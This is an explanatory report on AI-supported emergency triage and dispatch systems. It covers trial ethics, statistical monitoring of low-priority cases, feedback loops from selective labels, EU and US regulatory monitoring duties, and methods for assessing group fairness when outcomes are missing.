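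*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a smaller trial, which randomised 18,000 patients at an Istanbul hospital among three triage systems. The odds ratio for death in the department was 0.39 (interval 0.32 to 0.47) for the AI-supported system compared with the widely used Manchester system. A triage system can prevent deaths only by changing how soon and how well staff treat people, so an effect this large would require more than half of the deaths under the Manchester system to have been avoidable in this way. The narrow interval is also odd. If it comes from a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, roughly 6% of the Manchester group must have died in the department, far more than emergency departments normally see. The result needs repeating elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

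### Is it right to randomise who waits?

Under research ethics, patients' treatment can usually be randomised only when experts don't know which option is better, a condition called equipoise. Randomising urgency seems to break this rule, because sending ambulances by lot sometimes means leaving the caller the dispatcher believes is sicker to wait. Callers can't give meaningful consent in the middle of an emergency, and a trial can also delay people outside it who are waiting for the same ambulances.

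Randomising only near-ties, where nobody can say who should go first, preserves equipoise but limits what researchers can learn. If the system ranks a caller with a heart attack at the very bottom, that caller is not in a near-tie with anyone about to get an ambulance, so the trial would never test the most serious kind of error. Model uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to which cases are ties. In the orange comparisons in Sweden, where the model was uncertain, its choice still had the highest NEWS about two thirds of the time.

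Another reply is to randomise the advice and leave the response to staff, as the Swedish and Danish researchers did. Randomisation then doesn't decide who waits, and a dispatcher who hears something alarming can act on it. This doesn't fully answer the objection. In Copenhagen, the software withheld correct alerts in 336 calls about cardiac arrests, and dispatchers failed to recognise 32 of those arrests. The defence is that nobody knew beforehand whether the alerts would help, and the trial did not find that they did.

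Randomising advice also requires more callers, because staff would often have made the same choice anyway. When dispatchers in Sweden saw the score, the share of comparisons in which they chose the model's top patient rose by 27 percentage points. If advice changed the response for 27% of callers and doubled their rate of preventable death from 0.02% to 0.04%, the rate across the whole arm would rise only to about 0.025%, and each arm would need about 1.2 million callers.

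A service can also introduce the system in stages. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the new system in an order decided by lottery, and researchers compare sites that have switched with those that have not. Heinzen, Wilson and colleagues planned this kind of trial for a model used in primary care, in *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*. Few services could switch every dispatch centre on the same day, so they would have to choose an order even without a trial. Because all callers to a centre are under the same system at a given time, the comparison includes both the effect on a caller who is moved up the queue and the effect on anyone delayed as a result.

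The drawback is that a service has few dispatch centres, and data on the new system come, on average, from later in the trial than data on the old one. A flu epidemic in the final months could therefore make the new system look dangerous unless the analysis allows for the season. Callers to the same centre also tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information than an independent caller would. A simple trial that randomised whole centres would need 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many callers as one that randomised individual callers, where m is the number of callers per centre and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between centres. With 10,000 callers per centre and a ρ of only 0.0001, the 118,000 callers needed per arm would double to about 236,000.

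Randomising staff creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls*, a Danish trial, divided 20 dispatchers into two groups of ten. With so few people, one unusually good dispatcher can noticeably change a group's results, however many calls the group takes.

Public trust can also suffer if a service does not explain a trial beforehand. Before the Washington trial began, local activists objected that nobody had told them about the changes to the emergency line, according to The Lab @ DC's *Can nurses at the 911 call center improve care?* The researchers invited the activists to discuss the design, and concluded that they should register such studies publicly and involve residents earlier.

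## How should low-priority cases be followed up once a system is running?

Callers, staff and software keep changing after a trial ends, so a prioritisation system still needs checking while it is in use. The simplest way is to draw a random sample of low-ranked cases every month and find out what each one needed. A nurse can phone the caller back, a crew can visit, or an analyst can search hospital and death records. A call-back within the hour gives a close measure of need at the time of ranking, and the nurse can send an ambulance if the caller has got worse. A record search costs less, but it finds only people the register holder can identify. Unlike trigger tools and audits of deaths, which pick out suspicious cases, a random sample gives an estimate of the rate of missed need among all low-ranked cases.

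Following up more high-ranked cases can't replace sampling low-ranked ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for any filter that selects items for review, such as the searches lawyers use to find relevant documents. If outcomes are known only for high-ranked cases, the records would look the same even if every low-ranked case had need, and no method can rule that out without further assumptions.

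### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a service follows up n random low-ranked callers and finds nobody in need. If the true share with need is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p) to the power n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this rule of thumb comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a sample of 300 low-priority calls contains no cases of need, the true rate of need could still be as high as 1%. With a sample of 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1%, or 100 people a year if the service ranks 100,000 calls low annually.

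More sophisticated methods can't do much better than random sampling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that ruling out m or more misses among N low-ranked cases requires following up a number of cases proportional to N/m, even if the method chooses each case based on earlier results and knows the outcome of every high-ranked case. In the 10,000-call example, ruling out 80 or more misses among the 8,000 low-ranked calls takes a random sample of about 300 with no misses.

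A low limit on the need rate does not guarantee a low miss rate. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, where 1% of all items are relevant, a filter whose misses make up no more than 0.5% of all items could still miss half of the relevant ones.

Samples from a real dispatch service will usually contain some callers in need. The table shows what the service in the 10,000-call example could conclude if it knew that 800 high-ranked callers were in need and found that 2.5% of its sample were too, matching the true rate.

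| Low-ranked calls sampled | Need found | 95% range for the low-priority need rate | Range for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1.1–5.7% | 64–90% |
| 400 | 10 | 1.4–4.5% | 69–88% |
| 800 | 20 | 1.6–3.8% | 72–86% |

These ranges assume that the service learns the outcome of everyone it samples. Suppose it samples 400 callers, reaches 320 and finds eight in need. The outcomes of the other 80 are unknown, and some may be unreachable because they are in hospital, so the rate in the sample could be anything from 2% to 22%. Tracing every caller in a sample of 200 would be more informative, so it makes sense to sample fewer callers and spend the money on finding all of them.

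Follow-up can also miss cases of real need. If a nurse on the phone detects only 80% of them, 3,000 call-backs that find none rule out a rate above 0.125%, not 0.1%. This correction requires measuring the nurse's detection rate, for example by sending crews to some of the same callers.

### Sampling some calls more heavily

A service may want to look harder at calls that only just missed a high priority, at complaints that worry its doctors, or at small groups of callers who would hardly appear in a simple random sample. Stratified sampling divides the calls into such groups and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. Suppose the model's scores divide the 8,000 low-ranked calls into three bands:

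| Score | Calls | Need | Sampled | Need found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 60 | 200 | 4 | 15 |
| Lowest | 4,000 | 40 | 200 | 2 | 20 |

In the raw sample, 46 of 800 callers were in need, which would scale up to 460 misses among the 8,000. Weighting each caller by the number of calls they represent gives the correct estimate of 40 × 2.5 + 4 × 15 + 2 × 20 = 200.

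This design finds more than twice as many misses as a simple random sample of 800, which helps show what went wrong. It does not make the estimate of 200 noticeably more precise, because each caller found in the lowest band counts as 20, so finding one more or fewer by chance shifts the estimate by 20. A service that mainly wants a miss rate should spread its sample more evenly. To assess one complaint, it needs enough calls of that kind, since even if 60 calls about back pain revealed no need, the true need rate could still be 5%.

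*PinSieve* (2026) describes a working system of this type that selects online content for closer quality checks. The software passes the lowest-risk items automatically, and staff audit some of them. The system logs each item's chance of an audit so that the developers can weight the results. They cap extreme weights to keep any one item from dominating the estimate, but this leaves some misses out of it. In the table above, a cap of 10 would reduce the estimate from 200 misses to 160.

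*PinSieve* sets its cut-offs on one month's data and then freezes them for the next month. This separation matters because, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain, a model changed to catch the misses in a sample will do well on that sample whether or not it has improved elsewhere. Even learning that a model failed the audit gives developers some information about the sample. They can use the old sample to design the next version, but they need a fresh sample to test it.

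### Which missing outcomes are worth recovering?

Random samples spend most of their budget on callers who turn out to be fine. Mansouri, who uses odds-based limits on hidden outcomes to calculate a range of possible error rates, also asks which of those outcomes an analyst should recover first. Mansouri proves that, for a fixed model, the cheapest way to narrow the range is to rank hidden cases by

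(width of the allowed range for the outcome's probability) × (how much the outcome would change the model's error) / cost

and to work down the list. Mansouri counts only the part of each error above a chosen threshold, because the aim is to measure a model's worst predictions. With the threshold at zero, the calculation is easy to follow. The table applies it to three invented callers, with a factor of 3 on the odds and squared error as the measure. The model's prediction for each equals the need rate among similar callers with follow-up.

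| Predicted need | Allowed range | Width, in points | Change in squared error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7–5.8% | 5.1 | 0.96 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 7.7–42.9% | 35.2 | 0.60 | 21.1 |
| 50% | 25–75% | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If a model gives three callers risks of 50%, 20% and 2%, the outcome of the caller at 50% is the least certain, but finding it out adds nothing to an estimate of the model's squared error, which will be 0.25 for that caller either way. If all three cost the same to trace, the caller at 20% comes first. If that caller needs a home visit costing five times as much as a record search for the caller at 2%, the caller at 2% comes first.

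The order of follow-up depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. If that is the number of misses, every caller in need counts equally, so only the uncertainty about each caller and the cost of following up matter, and the caller with a 50% chance of being in need would go to the top.

Mansouri tested the rule on the LendingClub loans, again hiding some of the known outcomes. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty when the rule selected them, compared with 16% when they were selected at random. In a second experiment, Mansouri retrained the model after each batch of recovered outcomes. The rule then led to slightly smaller errors on the worst predictions than random selection did (0.854 against 0.868), but a slightly larger average error (0.1362 against 0.1347).

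The gain is large, but nobody seems to have tried the method on triage. In the experiment, all the loans cost the same to trace, and the theory ignores sampling error in the recovered cases. The method also recovers only outcomes that already exist somewhere, so it can't establish the condition of a caller whom nobody examined in time. And the answer depends on the factor of 3, so a service would have to spend part of its budget on a random sample to check that factor, and only the rest on the cases that the rule puts first.

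### When a model learns from its own decisions

Many developers regularly retrain their models on recent records. A prioritisation system influences which outcomes enter those records, so retraining can reinforce an early mistake.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 calls a month about back pain and 1,000 about dizziness, and can send a fast ambulance to half of these calls. Of the callers, 6% of those with back pain and 4% of those with dizziness need one. The developers start with a sample of 50 calls of each kind. By chance, only one back pain caller in the sample needs a fast ambulance, while three dizzy callers do, so the model ranks dizziness first. The service then learns the outcomes of 90% of high-ranked calls and 10% of low-ranked ones.

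| First month | Back pain | Dizziness |
|---|---|---|
| Callers with need | 60 | 40 |
| Rank | Low | High |
| Outcomes known | 100 | 900 |
| Need found | 6 | 36 |
| Risk that the retrained model learns | 0.6% | 3.6% |

In the last row, the developers treat every call without a recorded emergency as a call without need. The retrained model rates dizziness as six times as risky as back pain, although dizziness is actually less risky. In the second month the service again finds need in six callers with back pain and 36 with dizziness. The model predicted exactly these numbers, so it looks perfectly accurate. Its apparent miss rate is 6 in 42, or 14%, but its true miss rate is 60%.

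Dividing by the calls with known outcomes would have given 6% for back pain and 4% for dizziness, and the model would have been corrected after a month. But this works only because the service followed up 100 callers with back pain for reasons unrelated to need. If it had followed up none, the model would have kept its first estimate of 2%, however much new data on dizziness came in. Following up a small random sample of low-ranked calls, with the right weights, allows such errors to be corrected.

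*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) treats the size of the follow-up sample, and whether it should change over time, as a trade-off between losses from learning now and better decisions later. When all cases look alike, the best policy is a cut-off that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, and when cases fall into a limited number of types, it is a separate cut-off for each type.

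Following up generously at first is worthwhile because it helps show how common need is. Suppose a service knows that either 2% or 10% of callers with a new complaint are in need, considers both rates equally likely, and values finding one caller in need as much as 15 call-backs. The average rate is 6%, so each call-back brings an expected benefit worth 0.9 call-backs, slightly less than the effort it takes. But 100 call-backs waste the effort of only about ten on average, and they will usually show which rate is right. If it is 10%, calling back the next 1,000 callers brings a net benefit worth 500 call-backs.

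Wei's setting is harder than triage in one respect, because a bank can see whether an applicant repays only by lending the money, while an ambulance service can phone a low-ranked caller without sending a vehicle. However, a service shouldn't stop following up low-ranked callers entirely once its staff feel confident, because rates of need change with the seasons, new illnesses and new software.

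The US tax authority has for years accepted that its random audits place a considerable burden on honest taxpayers it has no particular reason to suspect. A phone call from a nurse is a much lighter burden, and some callers will be glad of it.

### Running a model silently

Before a service switches to a new model, it can run the model silently, scoring every live call while staff continue to use the current system and never see the scores. This exposes technical faults that tests on old records can miss. For example, a nurse may fill in a field only after the call has ended, so the field is complete in the archive but empty when the model scores the call.

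Silent running also shows which calls the two systems rank differently. Suppose the new model would move 300 of the 10,000 calls from low to high priority and 300 from high to low. If the service follows up all 600 and finds 30 callers in need among those moving up and ten among those moving down, the new model would rank 20 more callers in need as high priority, raising sensitivity from 80% to 82%. But both systems rank another 7,700 calls as low priority, and 170 of those callers are also in need. Without a sample from that group, the service would know that the new model misses 20 fewer callers in need, but not that it still misses 180.

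A silent run also cannot show how staff would react to the model. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers chose the model's top patient far more often when they could see the scores, and nobody could have predicted the size of that change from the comparisons with hidden scores. Waiting times during a silent run also still come from the old system. Once the new model goes live, it will change who waits and which outcomes are recorded, so monitoring has to start again.

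### Legal duties to monitor

The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The list in *Annex III*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, includes AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches responders or sets their priorities, and emergency patient triage systems. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples, including software that listens to calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and software that ranks patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically. A tool that only transcribes calls is not high-risk.

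These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under EU product safety law, which includes many medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, probably including many dispatch centres, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

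The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance after release, throughout its lifetime. The data "may be provided by deployers", the organisations that use the system, or come from other sources. The article does not mention cases that nobody followed up, so a provider could perhaps comply by analysing whatever outcomes it happens to receive.

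The duty arguably goes further. Providers must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy (Future of Life Institute, *Article 15*). They must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. A provider that states a sensitivity can't verify it without outcomes for low-ranked cases. But the Act does not prescribe a measure, so a provider could instead state the positive predictive value, which needs outcomes only for high-ranked cases.

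Two other provisions partly address the problem. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. It does not cover a model that is never retrained, although that model's rankings still affect which outcomes staff record. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to examine their data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs, and to identify data gaps that prevent compliance. Developers must therefore notice missing outcomes, but they are not required to collect them.

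The rules on reporting harm depend on somebody noticing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. Nobody had filed a report on any of the six harmed patients whom the Swedish reviewers found through hospital records, so under this rule the reporting period would not have started for any of them.

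The instructions for use could close much of the gap. The European Commission's *Article 26* obliges deployers to monitor a system according to those instructions, so if the provider tells them to follow up a random sample of low-ranked calls each month, they have to do it. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a study that waits for hospital and death records. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, and could include such a sample in it.

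The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some triage software as medical devices. Its category for software that alerts doctors to urgent scans covers only programs that leave every scan in the reading queue. A radiologist still reads the low-ranked scans, so the hospital can use those readings to find urgent scans the software missed. By contrast, callers whom a dispatch system ranks low are not guaranteed a later review. The agency's rules on reporting harm have the same weakness as the European ones, because the manufacturer's 30 days to report a death or serious injury begin only when it learns that its device may have been involved.

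## Can a ranking be shown fair when outcomes are missing?

A prioritisation system with an acceptable overall miss rate may still miss far more emergencies among older callers, or among people who speak little of the dispatcher's language. To find out, a service has to calculate error rates for each group. This is hard because groups can differ in how much follow-up they get as well as in how accurately the system ranks them.

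### Which comparisons need outcomes for low-ranked cases?

Equal miss rates mean that callers in need are equally likely to be ranked low, whatever their group. Equal low-priority need rates mean that low-ranked callers are equally likely to be in need in every group. For systems that give scores, equal calibration means that callers with the same score are equally likely to be in need in every group.

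All three require outcomes for low-ranked cases. Without them, an analyst can check calibration only for scores above the cut-off. Calibration also depends on the outcome chosen. For example, the care-management algorithm was well calibrated for cost but underestimated illness in Black patients.

Two other comparisons are easier. The share of each group that the system ranks high requires no outcomes, and positive predictive value requires them only for high-ranked cases, so a service that can't trace its low-ranked callers can still publish both.

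A system can rarely pass every fairness test. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 87% in two groups, but 10% of callers in the first group are in need and 12% in the second. Among callers ranked low priority, 2.5% of the first group and 3.0% of the second will then be in need, even though the system treats people with the same need alike. The miss rate, which is 20% in both groups, matters most to a caller in an emergency.

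### Two groups of 5,000 callers

Suppose the callers in the 10,000-call example fall into two groups of 5,000. The system ranks 1,000 callers in each group high, and the service learns the outcomes of 90% of these high-ranked callers. It learns the outcomes of 10% of low-ranked callers in group A but only 4% in group B, perhaps because fewer people in group B have an identity number on record.

| | Group A | Group B |
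|---|---|---|
| Callers with need | 500 | 600 |
| With need, ranked high | 400 | 400 |
| With need, ranked low | 100 | 200 |
| Need found among high-ranked callers | 360 | 360 |
| Need found among low-ranked callers | 10 | 8 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The system misses twice as many emergencies in group B, yet its apparent sensitivity is slightly higher there. The two easy comparisons don't show the gap either, since in both groups the system ranks 20% of callers high and 40% of those callers have need.

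Enforcing equal apparent sensitivity could make things worse, because software could achieve it by giving a low rank to about 31 more callers with need in group B, cutting the true sensitivity there from 66.7% to 61.5%. Even with the true figures, a developer could equalise the miss rates by missing 67 more emergencies in group A. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, warn against this kind of "leveling down", which helps nobody in the worse-served group.

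If follow-up within each rank is unrelated to need, the standard correction for verification bias, applied to each group separately, recovers 80% and 67%. But the need rates among low-ranked callers are based on 8 of 160 callers in group B (5%) and 10 of 400 in group A (2.5%), and chance could easily produce that gap. The service would need to follow up about 900 random low-ranked callers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

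Hidden differences between low-ranked callers who were followed up and those who were not could also explain the gap between groups. The system would serve both groups equally well if, in group A, the odds of need were about 1.5 times higher among low-ranked callers who were not followed up than among those who were, and in group B about 1.5 times lower.

### When doctors test one group less

Unequal follow-up can also cause a model to underestimate need in a group. Many developers count patients without a test result as healthy. If the service in the example did this, it would record need in 0.25% of low-ranked callers in group A and 0.2% in group B, although the true rate is twice as high in group B as in group A. A model trained on those records would predict slightly less need in group B.

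In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) worked out when this creates a gap in accuracy between groups. They call a difference in testing rates disparate censorship, and they call a group undertested if its members are less likely to be tested than equally risky people in another group. Testing rates may differ because risk differs, so disparate censorship does not prove undertesting.

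One measure of accuracy was the AUROC within each group. The other was the chance that a sick patient from one group scores higher than a healthy patient from the other group. The second measure suits triage because everyone waits in the same queue.

If the two groups have the same features and the same risk at each value of those features, the model can't tell them apart, so undertesting creates no gap between them. But the model will still have learned to underrate certain patients in both groups.

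In simulations where one group was at higher risk, the gap in AUROC grew as the testing threshold for that group rose. Undertesting the lower-risk group instead never produced a gap above 0.01. The higher-risk group contains most of the sick patients, so undertesting it hides more disease.

Gaps also appeared when the signs of disease differed between groups and doctors tested everyone by similar criteria. Heart attacks, for example, can cause different symptoms in women and men. All these results come from simulations in which the researchers knew who was sick. A hospital would not know this.

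Chang and colleagues then looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, covering 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Doctors ordered several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays, significantly less often for Black patients. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove undertesting, because they did not compare patients at equal risk.

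### Who gets too low a rank?

Some studies compare groups without using outcomes. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* reports that women at one hospital waited an average of 10.9 minutes for triage and men 10.3, a difference the researchers consider too small to matter clinically. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* cites research in which US patients with the same main complaint got different triage scores depending on their race, ethnicity or language. Patients with the same complaint can differ in need, so a difference in scores is not necessarily an error.

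Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, used a reference standard to assess 74,564 visits to 15 US emergency departments by children with mental health or behavioural symptoms. They judged each child's need from first vital signs, emergency drugs, the number of tests and other resources used, and whether the hospital admitted the child. This gave them outcomes for low-ranked children who stayed to be examined. They excluded children who left before anyone saw them, and this group may include some of the worst cases of undertriage.

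Staff undertriaged 8.3% of Black children, 8.1% of Hispanic children and 8.5% of white children, so the raw rates show no disadvantage for Black or Hispanic children. After adjustment for hospital, age, time of arrival and other factors, the odds of undertriage rather than correct triage were 28% higher for Black children and 46% higher for Hispanic children than for white children. The gap may be absent from the raw rates because Black and Hispanic children more often went to hospitals with less undertriage overall. Undertriage was more common among children whose families preferred Spanish than among those whose families preferred English, both before adjustment (10.4% against 8.3%) and after it.

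The reference standard depends partly on how staff treated the children. If staff order fewer tests for one group, fewer of its low-ranked children will count as undertriaged. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that biased care could distort their results. Biased care can also increase a group's apparent undertriage. Emergency drugs included injections to restrain a child, so a child whom staff placed at the second-highest level and sedated within an hour counted as undertriaged. If staff sedate Black children more readily, some of those children's apparent undertriage reflects that difference in sedation.

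*EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* compares the ambulance dispatch priorities of severely injured patients in the Oslo area. After adjustment for the type and severity of injury, women had 81% higher odds of a low priority than men, and people over 66 had about 70% higher odds than younger adults. The adjustment may hide some of the age gap, because many older patients had fallen from a low height and dispatchers often gave such falls a low priority. Comparing only people with the same type of injury leaves out the harm this practice does to older people as a group.

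The injury scores came from a trauma registry. During the study, two smaller hospitals did not search for severely injured patients whom no trauma team had met. An older woman with a serious but unrecognised injury is the kind of patient who would be missing from the registry, so the true gaps could be larger.

Cardiac arrest is easier to study, because ambulance crews and registers usually record it whether or not the call-taker recognised it. The review *Ambulance service recognition of health inequalities and activities for reduction* cites US research in which call-takers took longer to recognise cardiac arrests in calls involving people who did not speak English.

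### Estimating each group's need

The main obstacle to calculating a miss rate for each group is that nobody knows how many people in the group were in need. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimates the equivalent number for bail, using the fact that New York courts assign judges to cases almost at random.

"Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions" calculates, for each judge, the share of Black defendants released and the share of those who then missed court or were arrested again (the misconduct rate). It fits a curve through the results for all 268 judges and extends it to a release rate of 100%. Nobody is detained at that rate, so the misconduct rate among released defendants is the rate for all Black defendants. The paper repeats this for white defendants. The method doesn't require judges to agree on which defendants are risky,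 which is an advantage over many leniency designs.

They estimate that 34.6% of white and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. The second figure may partly reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, since the outcome includes new arrests. In the same way, they estimate the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct and whom an algorithm would release, which is 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing gives

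22.6 / 34.6 = 65% and 21.3 / 43.6 = 49%

The algorithm would therefore release 65% of risky white defendants but only 49% of risky Black defendants, although race was not among its inputs. In triage, the same calculation would give each group's miss rate, but this kind of error harms a caller in need rather than benefiting them as it does a risky defendant.

The algorithm's release rate was 7.9 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, averaged over risky and safe defendants. Using only released defendants would have given a figure 1.2 points lower, so Arnold and colleagues conclude that selective labels matter little here. That probably depends on the setting, since New York judges release 73% of defendants and little extrapolation is needed to cover the rest.

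Triage is much harder. Suppose three clinicians see similar patients, test 20%, 30% and 40% of them, and find disease in 20%, 18% and 16% of those they test. Extending a straight line through these points implies that 4% of patients would have disease if everyone were tested. But the third clinician has already found disease in 6.4% of all their patients (40% × 16%), so the true figure can't be that low. The curve must flatten somewhere above a 40% testing rate, and the data don't show where.

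*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) extends the method to building algorithms. Its new bail algorithms removed the measured discrimination and also predicted misconduct more accurately, because they corrected for the missing outcomes.

### Would another model do as well with a smaller gap?

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) observe in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that many different models can be about equally accurate overall. An institution decides how much accuracy it will give up, and their software searches the models within that limit for the smallest and largest gaps between groups. A bank may find it easier to say how many extra defaults it can accept than how unequal its credit scores can be.

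This approach was tested on COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The alternatives were simple models based on age and number of previous offences, with an error within 1% of COMPAS's. The table shows the average score of Black defendants minus the average score of white defendants.

| Defendants compared | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
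| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any of the alternatives on every measure. That could matter in court. US law can require an institution to justify a practice that harms one racial group more than another, and a less harmful practice that works equally well undermines the justification. But the data exclude defendants who stayed in jail, and Coston and colleagues did not correct for this.

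One experiment addressed missing outcomes using 7,414 loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It simulated which applicants got loans and which would default, so the outcome was known for everyone. Judging models only on funded applicants understated the gaps between applicants from disadvantaged areas and the rest. Models trained with predicted outcomes for unfunded applicants had smaller gaps without losing accuracy. This approach assumes that no unrecorded factors affected both funding and default, which would often be false in dispatch.

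### How much hidden difference would close a gap?

Rambachan and colleagues drop that assumption and calculate a breakdown value for the difference in a Commonwealth Bank credit score's accuracy between applicants with below-median and above-median incomes. Among funded applications, the score's mean squared error was 0.169 for the lower-income group and 0.136 for the higher-income group, a 24.2% difference.

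The gap could be zero across all applications only if unfunded applicants were up to 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. A reader who finds that ratio implausible can conclude that the score's squared error is larger for people on lower incomes.

However, the AUROC was 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group, so the score ranked applicants about equally well in both. The squared errors are also surprisingly large. Only 2% of funded loans defaulted, so predicting no default for everyone would give an error of about 0.02. Either the score's probabilities were much too high, or the test data contained extra defaults. The gap between the income groups may therefore have more to do with the scale of the probabilities than with who gets a loan when the bank funds the lowest-risk applicants.

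### Should an unproven ranking have to wait?

A service that wants to replace its nurses' rankings with a model usually can't prove that either treats groups fairly. The case for blocking the model is that it will apply the same mistake to every call, and that retraining on its own results can entrench the mistake. A biased nurse affects only some callers, and colleagues may make up for it.

Staff can share a bias, which weakens the argument about nurses, and blocking a model leaves the resulting disparities in place. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) applied their method to New York's judges. The release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. They attribute at least 4.2 points of this gap to judges treating Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct differently, and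 they found such a difference in the decisions of 87% of judges.

Supporters add that algorithms are easier to examine than people. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that algorithms let people scrutinise the choices behind a decision, if developers keep the data and records. It also calls it naive to equate "algorithmic" with "objective". The New York results support this, since the algorithm's gap of 7.9 points was larger than the judges' 4.2, although the judges' figure is a cautious estimate.

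A service can often answer the narrower question of whether the new ranking would leave either group worse off than the old one. To do this, it can run the new model silently, follow up every caller whom the two systems rank differently, and count missed emergencies separately for each group. Suppose the silent run shows that the model would miss 10 fewer emergencies in group A and 30 fewer in group B. The miss rate would then fall in both groups, and it would fall more in group B unless that group has at least three times as many emergencies as group A.

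That would be a good reason to allow the switch, even though the model would still miss 28% of emergencies in group B and 18% in group A. If the service won't pay for this follow-up, its case for switching is weak, because the change could leave group B worse off without anyone noticing.
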